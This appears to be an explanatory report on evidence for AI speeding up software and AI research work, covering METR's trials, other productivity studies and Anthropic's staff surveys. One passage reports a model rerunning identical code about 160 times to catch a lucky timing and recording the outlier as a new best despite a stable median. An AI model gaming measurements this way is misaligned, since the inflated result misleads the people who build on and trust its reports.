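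Nobody seriously disputes that the developers knew the code unusually well. Joel Becker, a lead author, said "our setting was weird". The paper suggests that AI could well speed up small new projects or work on unfamiliar code, and several controlled experiments on simpler tasks had already found speed-ups. The developers' familiarity with the code limits where the result applies, but it gives no reason to doubt that they were slower with AI on these tasks.

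Ruben Bloom, a developer of the discussion site LessWrong who took part in the trial, raised a subtler problem in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. Bloom held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and left out large, open-ended jobs because they were hard to fit into the study's format. AI may have helped most with those tasks. The coin flip still gives a fair comparison for the tasks Bloom submitted, but their average result is weak evidence about the ones left out. This is a selection effect, a bias that arises when the tasks or people in a study differ from those outside it.

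Bloom thought AI could plausibly have slowed the work down in February 2025, but found a slowdown much harder to believe by July because the models had improved so much. Another commenter replied that Bloom seemed to be looking for reasons to dismiss an unwelcome result. Bloom answered that the result was a reason to put less trust in feeling faster, and that the real worry was people applying the result too widely. The estimate for Bloom alone ranged from a 40% speed-up to a 200% slowdown, and one of the study's authors agreed that the figures for individual developers were extremely noisy. Bloom's account is therefore useful evidence about which tasks went into the trial, but we can't determine from Bloom's memory or the data whether AI slowed Bloom down.

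The revised paper adds that developers who rely heavily on AI may have been less likely to sign up and lists this among the factors with an unclear effect.

### Why the perception gap is the sturdier finding

In a later post about how it presented the trial, METR said it had considered giving the main chart a title about developers overestimating their speed-up. It thought this was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers", partly because the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for later models.

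Developers thought tasks had taken 0.80 times as long with AI, but the measured ratio was 1.19, so their estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). At the favourable end of the confidence interval, where AI made almost no difference to task times, they would still have been off by a factor of about 1.3. A slightly different random assignment of tasks could have turned the slowdown into no clear effect, but it would probably have left most of the gap between estimated and measured times. Recht, who thinks the error bars are of little use, also concludes from the study that people are far too optimistic about the gains from AI.

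METR still led with the slowdown. It was confident in the measurement, and the result was hard to reconcile with its earlier research, which had found that AI could do longer and longer tasks. Playing down the slowdown would have meant trusting that METR's existing view of AI was correct.

The gap is also relevant to staff surveys because of how the question was worded. After the study, Becker and colleagues asked each developer for one number for the whole period: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them half as fast, and 1 if it had made no difference. The developers had done tasks both with and without AI in the preceding weeks and had logged their times, so they had a much better basis for an answer than most employees would, but their average had barely changed from the forecast.

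The tasks that the developers expected to take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both groups. The developers also had some idea of where AI would help. On the third of tasks where they predicted the largest savings, AI didn't slow them down, and the slowdown grew as their predictions became more modest. But they misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. If the same is true elsewhere, a survey might be a decent guide to which kinds of work benefit most from AI but a poor guide to how large the benefit is.

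The factor of 1.5 is more useful as a rough sense of scale than as a standard correction, because there is no particular reason to think that people overestimate by the same factor with different tools, different work and a different question. That correction would reduce the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 to about 2.7x. An error of the size METR measured can lead people to report a 25% gain when they were actually slowed down. The error would have to be far larger for people to report 4x when there was no gain at all.

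### Use in threshold decisions

The 19% figure has almost no direct value for a threshold decision in 2026. It comes from short maintenance jobs on mature software, done with tools that companies have since replaced several times. The trial did not cover code review, design discussions, or AI research decisions such as which experiment to run or what a strange result means. It would have been good evidence against a claim that an AI tool halved the time this kind of work took in early 2025, but no AI developer's threshold is about that. METR (2026) thought it likely that software developers were getting more of a speed-up by early 2026, although its follow-up trial could not measure how much.

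The trial's method is more relevant here than its result. METR told participants in their instructions that one reason for the study was to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research and create a feedback loop, and it later described the approach as promising for early warning. An AI company could run the same kind of trial on its own engineers, with their own projects and its newest internal models. It would then have a measured speed factor to compare with its survey results, at least for tasks small enough to randomize. To estimate a progress multiplier from that factor, it would still need assumptions about the rest of its researchers' work and about computing power.

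A trial like this can also measure work that automatic tests miss. When METR ran an AI agent by itself on a small set of the trial's tasks, the agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. In the trial, the time developers spent bringing such code up to their project's standard counted towards the result.

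## Controlled experiments that found speed-ups

Most controlled studies of AI tools have found productivity gains, unlike METR's trial. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) note that, with some exceptions, studies of generative AI in programming and other office work found gains of 15% to 50%. Most of those estimates are for autocomplete and chatbots, and there is much less evidence on agents.

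### Trials of the early tools

The first experiment took place in 2022, when GitHub Copilot was an autocomplete tool that suggested the next lines of code. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript and randomly chose 45 of them to use Copilot. Automatic tests determined when a program was finished, and faster programmers earned more, from $20 to $160. Programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 56% less than the 161 minutes the others took, which is a speed factor of 2.26x. These averages cover only the 70 people who finished, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in time is 21% to 89%.

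These programmers underestimated their gain, the opposite of the error METR found. They estimated it at 35% on average. But the control group, who had only watched a one-minute demonstration, also guessed 35%, so the answers may reflect what people expected of Copilot more than what they noticed while using it.

A one-hour exercise can't show how much more people get done in an ordinary week. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, pooled three experiments in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company gave AI code autocomplete to some of their developers at random. Among the 4,867 developers, those with access completed 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%. The individual experiments were noisy. An earlier analysis,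 which *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises, put the gain at 13% to 22% at Microsoft and 8% to 9% at Accenture.

The freelancers' 2.26x speed-up and the companies' 26% increase in output are compatible. By Amdahl's law, a tool that makes 37% of a developer's work 2.26x faster raises total output by 26%.

*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial that Google ran in mid-2024. In it, 96 Google engineers added a logging service to code they had not seen before, half of them with three AI features in their editor. The engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and the others 114, a statistically significant difference. After adjusting for factors such as seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, a speed-up of 1.27x. The interval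 for that estimate runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it narrowly includes zero effect.

*Dear Diary* (2024) cites a trial at ANZ Bank in which programmers were 42% more productive with Copilot on set exercises. The paper's own randomized workplace trial found no significant change in merged pull requests. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), 151 participants, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a small Java application. AI reduced the median time by 31%, and by 56% for habitual users. Other developers then extended the code without AI, and they were no faster when the code had been written with AI.

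### Experiments with coding agents

In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) report what they call the first controlled study of developers working with agents. According to RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, 20 experienced Copilot users each solved tasks with both Copilot and the agent OpenHands, in random order. The agent reduced the effort they needed and sometimes completed tasks they might not have completed themselves. Nobody worked without AI, so the study doesn't measure how much either tool helps overall.

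*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports the closest thing to a trial on research work. Five people tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers, half in machine learning and half in social science, by getting the original code to run. Each attempt was randomly assigned to be done by hand or with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4. Across 50 attempts, manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as those with Codex. The standard error implies an interval of very roughly 1.6 to 2.7 times.

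This may understate the gain. Five of the 25 manual sessions hit the three-hour limit, and none of the non-manual sessions did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with Codex, the agent did nearly everything alone, which left the person free for other work. However, the five participants had co-written the study and knew which condition they were in, and nobody checked the answers against a verified result. The task also covered only a narrow part of research, since somebody else had already chosen the question, designed the experiment and written the code.

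The larger studies of agents are quasi-experiments. Developers chose whether to use the tool, so researchers had to estimate what those developers would have done without it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. They took active engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5, 2026, and modelled how their output had tracked that of engineers who never used one. They projected that relationship to the end of April to estimate the adopters' output without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than this estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their editors, so this is the gain from adding an agent to older AI tools.

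Early adopters may have been about to become more productive that spring anyway. To check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues reran the model as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, and it correctly showed almost no effect (a 1.1% fall, with an interval from a 10.6% fall to an 8.6% rise). That supports the method, but it can't rule out the influence of something else that happened in January, such as a product launch that kept the adopters busy.

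The study also compares different weeks for the same engineer. Compared with weeks when they didn't use an agent, engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Some of this could be reverse causation, because engineers have more occasions to use an agent in weeks when they code a lot.

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, and compared how the two people's activity changed. After 21 to 30 weeks, autocomplete had raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 36%, with an interval of about 30% to 42%. Agents that work alongside the developer raised it by 109% (104% to 114%). Agents that work unattended added commits equal to another 34% of the original level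 (29% to 38%). The three increases total about 180%.

These intervals don't account for the main worry, that people adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two products that don't use AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, was followed by a 23% rise in commits. Even if all of that 23% were bias, most of the 109% would remain.

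Much less of the extra code turned into finished software. The agents that work alongside developers raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases of new versions by 20%. Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as review. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. When σ is below 1, even unlimited code raises the output of the next stage by a factor of at most

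(1 − θ)^(σ ÷ (σ − 1)),

where θ is the percentage gain at that stage from 1% more code. If θ is 0.5, the limit is 1.26x. With σ at 0.5 it would be 2x, the same as Amdahl's limit for a job that is half coding. But the calculation holds human effort at the later stages fixed. Developers who spend less time writing code can spend more of it on review, so the real limit is probably higher.

Studies of the Cursor editor have produced conflicting results. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that organisations merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor introduced its agent, according to Plushcap. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) found that open-source projects that adopted Cursor added 29% more lines of code but did not make significantly more commits, and that the gain lasted only two months.

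### Why the results differ

| Study | People | Work | Tool | Effect of AI (95% interval) | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | Set task, new code | Autocomplete, 2022 | 56% less time (21% to 89% less) | Microsoft, GitHub, MIT |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers | Their usual work | Autocomplete | 26% more pull requests (6% to 46%) | The three companies |
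| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | Set task, unfamiliar code | Editor features, 2024 | 21% less time (40% less to 3% more) | Google |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Own tasks, very familiar code | Mostly Cursor, early 2025 | 19% more time (2% to 39% more) | METR |
| *Life After Benchmark Saturation* | 5 of its authors | Set papers, unfamiliar code | Codex agent, 2026 | 53% less time (roughly 39% to 63% less) | The participants |
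| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Microsoft engineers | Their usual work | Command-line agents, 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests (15% to 34%) | Microsoft |
| Demirer and colleagues | GitHub developers | Their usual work | Agents used alongside, 2025 | 109% more commits (104% to 114%), 20% more releases (15% to 25%) | Academics with Microsoft data |

Chance does not explain the conflict well. METR's and Google's intervals overlap slightly, where tasks take 2% to 3% longer with AI. But the two estimates differ by 0.41 on the logarithmic scale, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.16. If the true effects were equal, a gap this large would occur only about once in a hundred times.

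The choice of measure explains much of the difference between results. The same developers, with the same agents, look more than eight times as productive in lines of code but 1.2 times as productive in releases. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes in this literature; a single study typically uses five. Developers could take longer over each task and still make more commits if they worked more hours or committed their work in smaller pieces. METR's slowdown and the rise in commits on GitHub therefore don't strictly contradict each other, even though both concern tools from 2025.

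Differences in what was measured can't fully explain the results, because Google, METR and Peng and colleagues all measured time. Familiarity with the code fits these three results better. Peng and colleagues' freelancers started a new program and Google's engineers worked on code they had never seen, while METR's developers had spent years on their projects. The three-company trials offer some support for this. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that junior developers in those trials got most of the gain, and that senior developers who knew their code well sped up little or not at all.

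General experience is a weaker explanation. Peng and colleagues found hints that less experienced programmers gained more, while in Google's trial, senior engineers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft in 2026, the newest and the longest-serving engineers both gained more than those in between. The Microsoft result also suggests that newer agents help people who know a company's code, although long service there isn't the same as years on one project.

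The age of the tools can't explain METR's result either, because autocomplete from 2022 sped up work, while the much stronger tools of early 2025 did not.

Most of the positive studies come from companies that sell or build the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have shaped their work. But Jenna Butler, who co-wrote the Microsoft study, also co-wrote *Dear Diary*, which found no significant change. Demirer and colleagues relied on Microsoft's data and still reported the small effect on releases.

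The studies still conflict on whether speed-ups last. The gain in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* was gone after two months, and Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that a large early gain in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) also faded within a few months. Their own 24% gain at Microsoft showed no clear sign of fading over four months. They suggest that the 2026 agents are better than the older Cursor, and that averages over whole projects fall as less keen developers join in. Both explanations are plausible, but so is leftover bias from comparing people who chose an agent with people who didn't. The differences in design are probably large enough to account for METR's slowdown, but we can't tell how much each one contributes because the studies differ in several ways at once.

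### Research at frontier AI companies

No published trial has measured research progress at a frontier AI company. Google's trial took place at one, but it timed engineers on a logging task. Anthropic ran a randomized trial with software developers to test whether using AI gets in the way of learning skills.

Studies of AI-assisted research elsewhere don't supply the missing controlled evidence. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) followed twelve researchers through a 100-minute session but had no comparison group working without AI, so it could not estimate an effect. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which discusses research that people largely delegate to agents, notes the lack of controlled evaluations.

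The research group Epoch AI had language models estimate how long each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex code would have taken without AI. By these estimates, on 8% of the days on which someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the day's work would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built differently.

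A company running a trial on its own researchers would have to persuade them to do some of their work without AI. In METR's second trial, a growing number of developers refused to do this.

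## METR's late-2025 follow-up and why it gave no clear answer

METR started its second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the result of its first. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, and warned that they were unreliable. Tasks took slightly less time with AI, but the difference could be due to chance. Many developers had avoided working without AI, so the true speedup was probably larger, but the data can't show by how much.

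### The trial and its results

METR kept the basic design of the first trial. Ten of the 57 participants had been in it, and the 47 new ones came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones. The participants worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150.

Among the returning developers, tasks took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. That is a speed factor of 1.22x (0.92x to 1.61x). Among the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, or a speed factor of 1.04x (0.92x to 1.18x). Both intervals include no effect. The gap between the two groups is only about one standard error, so it may also be due to chance.

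The returning developers' result differs sharply from the 19% slowdown in the first trial, but the two figures cover different groups. The first covers 16 developers, and the second covers the ten who agreed to come back for a third of the pay. If both figures came from the same people doing the same kind of work, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 40 times. METR does think developers were getting more out of AI by early 2026, but it bases this on conversations with participants. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses the new data to suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", which is a stronger claim than the data alone support.

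### Missing developers and missing tasks

Randomization makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but it covers only the tasks that developers are willing to submit. In 2025 many open-source developers started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, and METR found that a growing share of them did not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. One developer from the first trial answered the new invitation with "I'm torn". The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely to decline to take part.

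Others joined but were selective about which tasks they submitted. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The pay cut probably made both problems worse. METR believes higher expectations of AI were the main cause, but pay fell while the tools were improving, so the two causes are hard to separate.

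Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin flip assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people give up on tasks that are going badly, the remaining no-AI tasks will look quicker than they should. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts, as METR did in the first trial, doesn't help much because they made the forecasts before they ran into trouble.

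Agents also made it hard to say how long a task took, because developers often did unrelated work while they waited. For example, a developer might spend 5 minutes giving instructions, leave the agent alone for 50 minutes and spend 5 minutes checking the result. The task would take an hour of elapsed time but only 10 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the speed factor is 1x measured by elapsed time and 6x measured by the developer's attention.

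Some developers said the quality of the finished work also differed, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. This could bias the result in either direction. METR judged that unfinished tasks, time logging and differences in quality were less serious problems than the missing developers and tasks.

### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. The developer submits 70 of them to the trial, and with AI these take 0.96 hours each. The other 30 are the ones AI is really good at. They would take 0.2 hours each with AI, and the developer holds them back. The trial finds a saving of 4%, but with AI the whole list takes

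70 × 0.96 + 30 × 0.2 = 73.2 hours,

a saving of about 27%. The true speed factor is 1.37x and the trial reports 1.04x, even though the coin flips were fair and the developer logged every task correctly. A larger trial wouldn't help, since the confidence interval would just get narrower around 4%.

Withholding a few long tasks can bias the result as much as withholding many short ones. If the 30 withheld tasks are replaced with a single task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, all the work together takes 90 hours by hand and 69.2 with AI. The true saving is then 23%, but the trial still shows 4%.

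The same arithmetic limits how much speedup the trial could have missed among its participants. Even if AI did all the withheld work instantly, halving the total time would require that work to make up about 48% of the hours new developers would need without AI, or 39% for returning developers. METR thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. If its estimates for the submitted tasks are roughly right, an overall speed factor of 2x for these participants seems unlikely, though a few very long tasks could make it possible. The calculation doesn't apply to developers who refused to take part.

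### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR considers its estimate a likely lower bound because the missing developers and tasks are the ones with the highest expected gains. That reasoning only requires people's expectations to be roughly related to the real effects. The first trial supports this assumption, because developers had some idea of which tasks AI would help with, even though they were badly wrong about its average effect.

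An independent reanalysis of the second trial's public data offers a little more support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, found that tasks took 6% less time with AI across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted, before random assignment, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a model that allowed the effect to vary between developers, the largest saving for any one person was 25%.

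The difference between 12% and 5% is weak evidence, though it is in the direction METR's argument requires. TFD gives no confidence intervals, and it uses the one-hour cut-off partly because higher cut-offs gave larger differences.

TFD also made a rough correction for selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing. It assumed that missing tasks would have saved 7 percentage points more time than observed ones, which is the difference between 12% and 5%. Averaging the observed 6% saving with 13% for the missing tasks gives 9.5%. For the developer with the largest gain, averaging 25% with 32% gives 28.5%. The midpoint of those two results is about 19%. TFD used unrounded numbers and got 20%, or a 1.25x speed-up. It deliberately leaned towards a large speed-up and stresses that no method can really correct for uncollected data.

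Even so, 20% could be too low. It is based on the assumption that the missing tasks resemble the best of the observed ones, but the developer who avoided 20-hour tasks described a 90% saving. If half of all tasks were missing, all tasks were equally long and AI saved 90% on the missing ones, the overall saving would be 48%. We can't tell from the data which assumption is closer to the truth.

A lower bound on time saved is also not a lower bound on value. Some developers told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, favoring ones that suited AI. Some of the withheld tasks may have been Cadillac tasks, which would raise the speed factor much more than the value gain.

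### Six other designs

METR listed six ways it might study productivity instead. Each removes some of the second trial's bias but has its own problems.

| Design | What it improves | What it adds or leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Short, intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | Fewer people refuse or hold back tasks | Long projects don't fit, and people can save AI-friendly work for later |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to hold back particular tasks | More people refuse, and differences between people add noise |
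| Fixed tasks | Participants can't choose the tasks | The task may be unlike their real work, and people can still refuse |
| Observational data | Nobody has to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, and nobody sees the work they would have done without it |
| Questionnaires | Nobody has to give up AI | The answers contain the perception gap |
| Evaluations of AI agents | No human participants | They measure what agents do alone, and the tests saturate |

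Higher pay is the most direct fix, but not a complete one. Ruben Bloom held back daunting tasks in the first trial even though it paid $150 an hour. A trial lasting a few days might do better, because people will put up with more for a short time, but it wouldn't measure the benefits of agents on work that takes weeks.

Randomizing developers would be a poor choice for a small study. Suppose about two thirds of developers have average times between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical time. With 57 developers split into two groups, the confidence interval around a true effect of zero would run from about 23% less time to 30% more. METR's design removes much of this noise by having each developer work both with and without AI. Developers assigned to work without AI for the whole study would also be the most likely to drop out.

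Observational studies can be far larger. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. The firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had adopted it with changes at those that had not yet done so. Coding productivity rose, but not all of the gain reached finished software, and with agents the bottleneck was code review. This method is reliable only if the timing of adoption was unrelated to how the firms were about to perform, but it can track results well beyond the individual task. For instance, MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer and colleagues found AI adoption led to more releases in popular app stores but no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

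METR has also tried estimating time savings from 5,305 transcripts of its own technical staff using Claude Code. For each person and day, METR (2026) divided the estimated time the tasks would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on them with AI. It measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. This avoids the problem of waiting time, which spoiled the logs in the trial. METR treats the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain, as Epoch AI does with its estimates for OpenAI's Codex code.

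An upper bound from transcripts and a lower bound from a trial would be useful together if they covered the same people. So far they don't, because METR's trial studied open-source developers and its transcripts came from its own staff.

Evaluations don't require anyone to give up AI, but they can become saturated, which is why companies turned to softer evidence. In early 2026 METR reported that even its expanded set of test tasks was nearly saturated. The title of a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, suggests that measurement has not become easier.

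### The rising price of a no-AI group

The refusals in METR's trial are part of a more general problem. The more useful AI becomes, the more output people lose by working without it. Suppose AI makes someone four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026, and a trial forbids AI on half of their tasks. Tasks that take an hour with AI take four hours without it, so the average rises to 2.5 hours and the person loses 60% of their usual output. If AI made them 1.2 times as fast, the loss would be 9%. A company would therefore lose the most output to a trial when its staff are close to a threshold.

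A trial could reduce the amount of lost work by forbidding AI on only one task in ten. If AI made participants four times as fast, they would then get through 77% of their usual work. But the no-AI group would be so small that the trial would need about 2.8 times as many tasks to be as precise as one with an even split, and participants could still hold back the tasks they least wanted to risk having to do without AI.

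The people who agree to work without AI also become less typical, because people who don't benefit much from it have less to lose by taking part. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, only the study's own authors worked without AI.

Researchers in other fields have met similar problems. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects human performance, in areas from biology to law. One had recruited law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Another expected control participants to cheat far more than in a drug trial, where they usually can't get the drug. Some studies use laptops that block AI sites, or let participants confess without penalty so that researchers can exclude their data. "Without AI" is also getting harder to define because so much ordinary software now includes it.

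A trial also goes out of date quickly. One of the experts pointed out that a study with human participants, unlike a benchmark, needs new people each time it is rerun on a new model. METR's second trial took about six months from start to publication.

### Comparing one model with another

One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI and vary which model they get. METR piloted this in November 2026, in the experiment reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.) People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

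This task is much closer to AI research than fixing bugs in open-source software, and nobody had to give up AI. But it has a clear numerical goal, like the kernel task in Anthropic's tests. The 1.8x is also the gain from replacing Opus 4.6 with Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5x as fast as they would be without AI, the total speedup with Fable 5 would be 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7x, and if Opus 4.6 made them 3x as fast, it would be 5.4x. The pilot had no group without AI, so we can't tell how large the total speedup was.

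AI companies could run a similar comparison on real work with little extra effort. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that companies often release new technology in phases anyway, since they can't give it to everyone at once. If a company chose at random which researchers got a new internal model first, it could compare their work with that of colleagues still using the old one. The gap in access would have to last long enough for people to learn to use the new model, and researchers who share code and ideas would blur the difference between the groups.

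Anthropic and OpenAI would still have to connect these results to the much older baselines in their thresholds. If a company compares each model only with the one before, it could find a modest gain every time and not notice how large the total gain has become. One of the experts called this the "boiling frog" problem. Multiplying the gains together would give the total, but it would also compound their errors, and the first comparison has to be with people working without AI.

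## Staff surveys on whether a model can replace a junior researcher

Surveys avoid the main problem in METR's trials because respondents don't have to give up AI. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic asked small groups of its technical staff whether each of at least five new models could do the job of an entry-level researcher. For each model, most respondents said no. Their answers are fairly good evidence that none of these models could take over a junior job unaided, but much weaker evidence about how much the models sped up research.

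The question came from Anthropic's policy at the time. One of its thresholds, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the job of a junior researcher who works remotely. Anthropic had promised stronger security for a model at that level, and a written case showing how the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing misaligned goals. Anthropic stressed that doing most of a junior researcher's short tasks would not be enough, because the job also requires coherent work over weeks.

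### Five surveys with changing questions

For Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had four researchers spend more than two hours testing whether the model could do their own research tasks. They took notes, estimated how much more productive it made them, and answered whether it could completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher. All four said no. To rule out the threshold, Anthropic had required that fewer than half of the respondents say yes and that their median productivity estimate be below 3x. Anthropic kept the question and both conditions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and all seven respondents said no, though the first condition would have allowed up to three to say yes.

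Anthropic's November survey on Claude Opus 4.5 had 18 respondents, most of them among the company's 30 heaviest users of Claude Code. Anthropic reported that none thought the model had crossed the threshold, although two, with significant caveats, called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher.

In February 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the question and the sample. It now asked whether there was a better than even chance of turning the model into a "drop-in replacement" for an L4, its entry-level grade, within three months. The model would stay the same, and the improvement would come from tools and scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory and ways to act. The 16 respondents included people in infrastructure and maintenance roles as well as researchers. Anthropic set no cutoff this time, but it expected that a model over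 the threshold would get many yes answers in most or all areas of Anthropic's research.

Of the 16 respondents, 11 said the model was unlikely to be able to replace a junior researcher within three months, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already possible" and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model qualified as a replacement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that one of the five never directly answered the question.

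In Anthropic's April survey on Claude Mythos Preview, one of 18 respondents said the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic didn't follow up with these respondents, but suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had.

The first answers were about equally favourable for the two models, with 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6 and at most 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview. That is odd, since Mythos Preview was much stronger on most tests. The samples are small enough that chance could explain it. Respondents may also have raised their standards as they got used to better models, or the new model may have improved mostly at things that weren't holding the old one back.

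The June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 has no section on the survey. It instead has sections on the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, how staff used it, and internal measures of acceleration. The September card for Mythos 5.1 has no survey section either. In its summary, Anthropic states that the model remains well below its human researchers and engineers. Anthropic doesn't mention a survey or explain the change in either card's summary. A likely reason is that the survey question no longer matches a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which now concerns replacing the entire research staff or doubling the pace of progress. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, because Anthropic still ran the survey for Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under the new policy.

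### What respondents thought was missing

The reasons respondents gave are arguably more useful than the counts. Users of Opus 4.5 told Anthropic that it excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked a human employee's grasp of the overall goal. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported two main gaps. The model couldn't manage a week-long task of ordinary ambiguity by itself, and it didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. Respondents also complained that it:

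- lacked "taste", for instance in finding simple solutions
- missed consequences of its changes that the tests didn't cover
- struggled to revise a plan when it got new information
- lost track of context in large codebases.

Two months later, Anthropic's list for Mythos Preview again included week-long ambiguous tasks, priorities and taste. It also included checking, following instructions, and "epistemics", which roughly means how well the model draws conclusions from evidence.

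Anthropic's internal reports give examples of the last few. In one, a user asked Mythos Preview whether a piece of code was necessary. The model gave two confident but contradictory answers, and ran the test that settled the question only when the user told it to. In another, while trying to make a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best.

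A junior researcher who did this would mislead any colleague who built on the result. Automatic tests can easily miss the fault, and a test that keeps the best of many runs could reward it. This is one reason to survey people who have worked with a model as well as look at its scores.

Some of these weaknesses persisted from one survey to the next while test scores rose. Anthropic wrote in April that several employees had worked full time for months on problems like those in the examples, and that it did not expect better instructions or more persistent feedback to solve them in general.

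### What a small count can support

Suppose a share p of similar staff would say yes, and the company asks n of them at random. The chance that all n say no is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the share at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ n).

If none of 16 respondents says yes, the upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes is about 17%. If the true share were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance that none of the 16 said yes. When some respondents say yes, the bound is the share at which there would be a 5% chance of getting that many yes answers or fewer.

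| Survey | Yes answers | Upper 95% bound on the share who would say yes |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 0 of 4 | 53% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 7 | 35% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 18 | 15% |
| Opus 4.6, as Anthropic reported it after follow-up | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |
| Mythos Preview, already a replacement | 1 of 18 | 24% |
| Mythos Preview, already or at even odds in three months | At most 5 of 18 | 50% |

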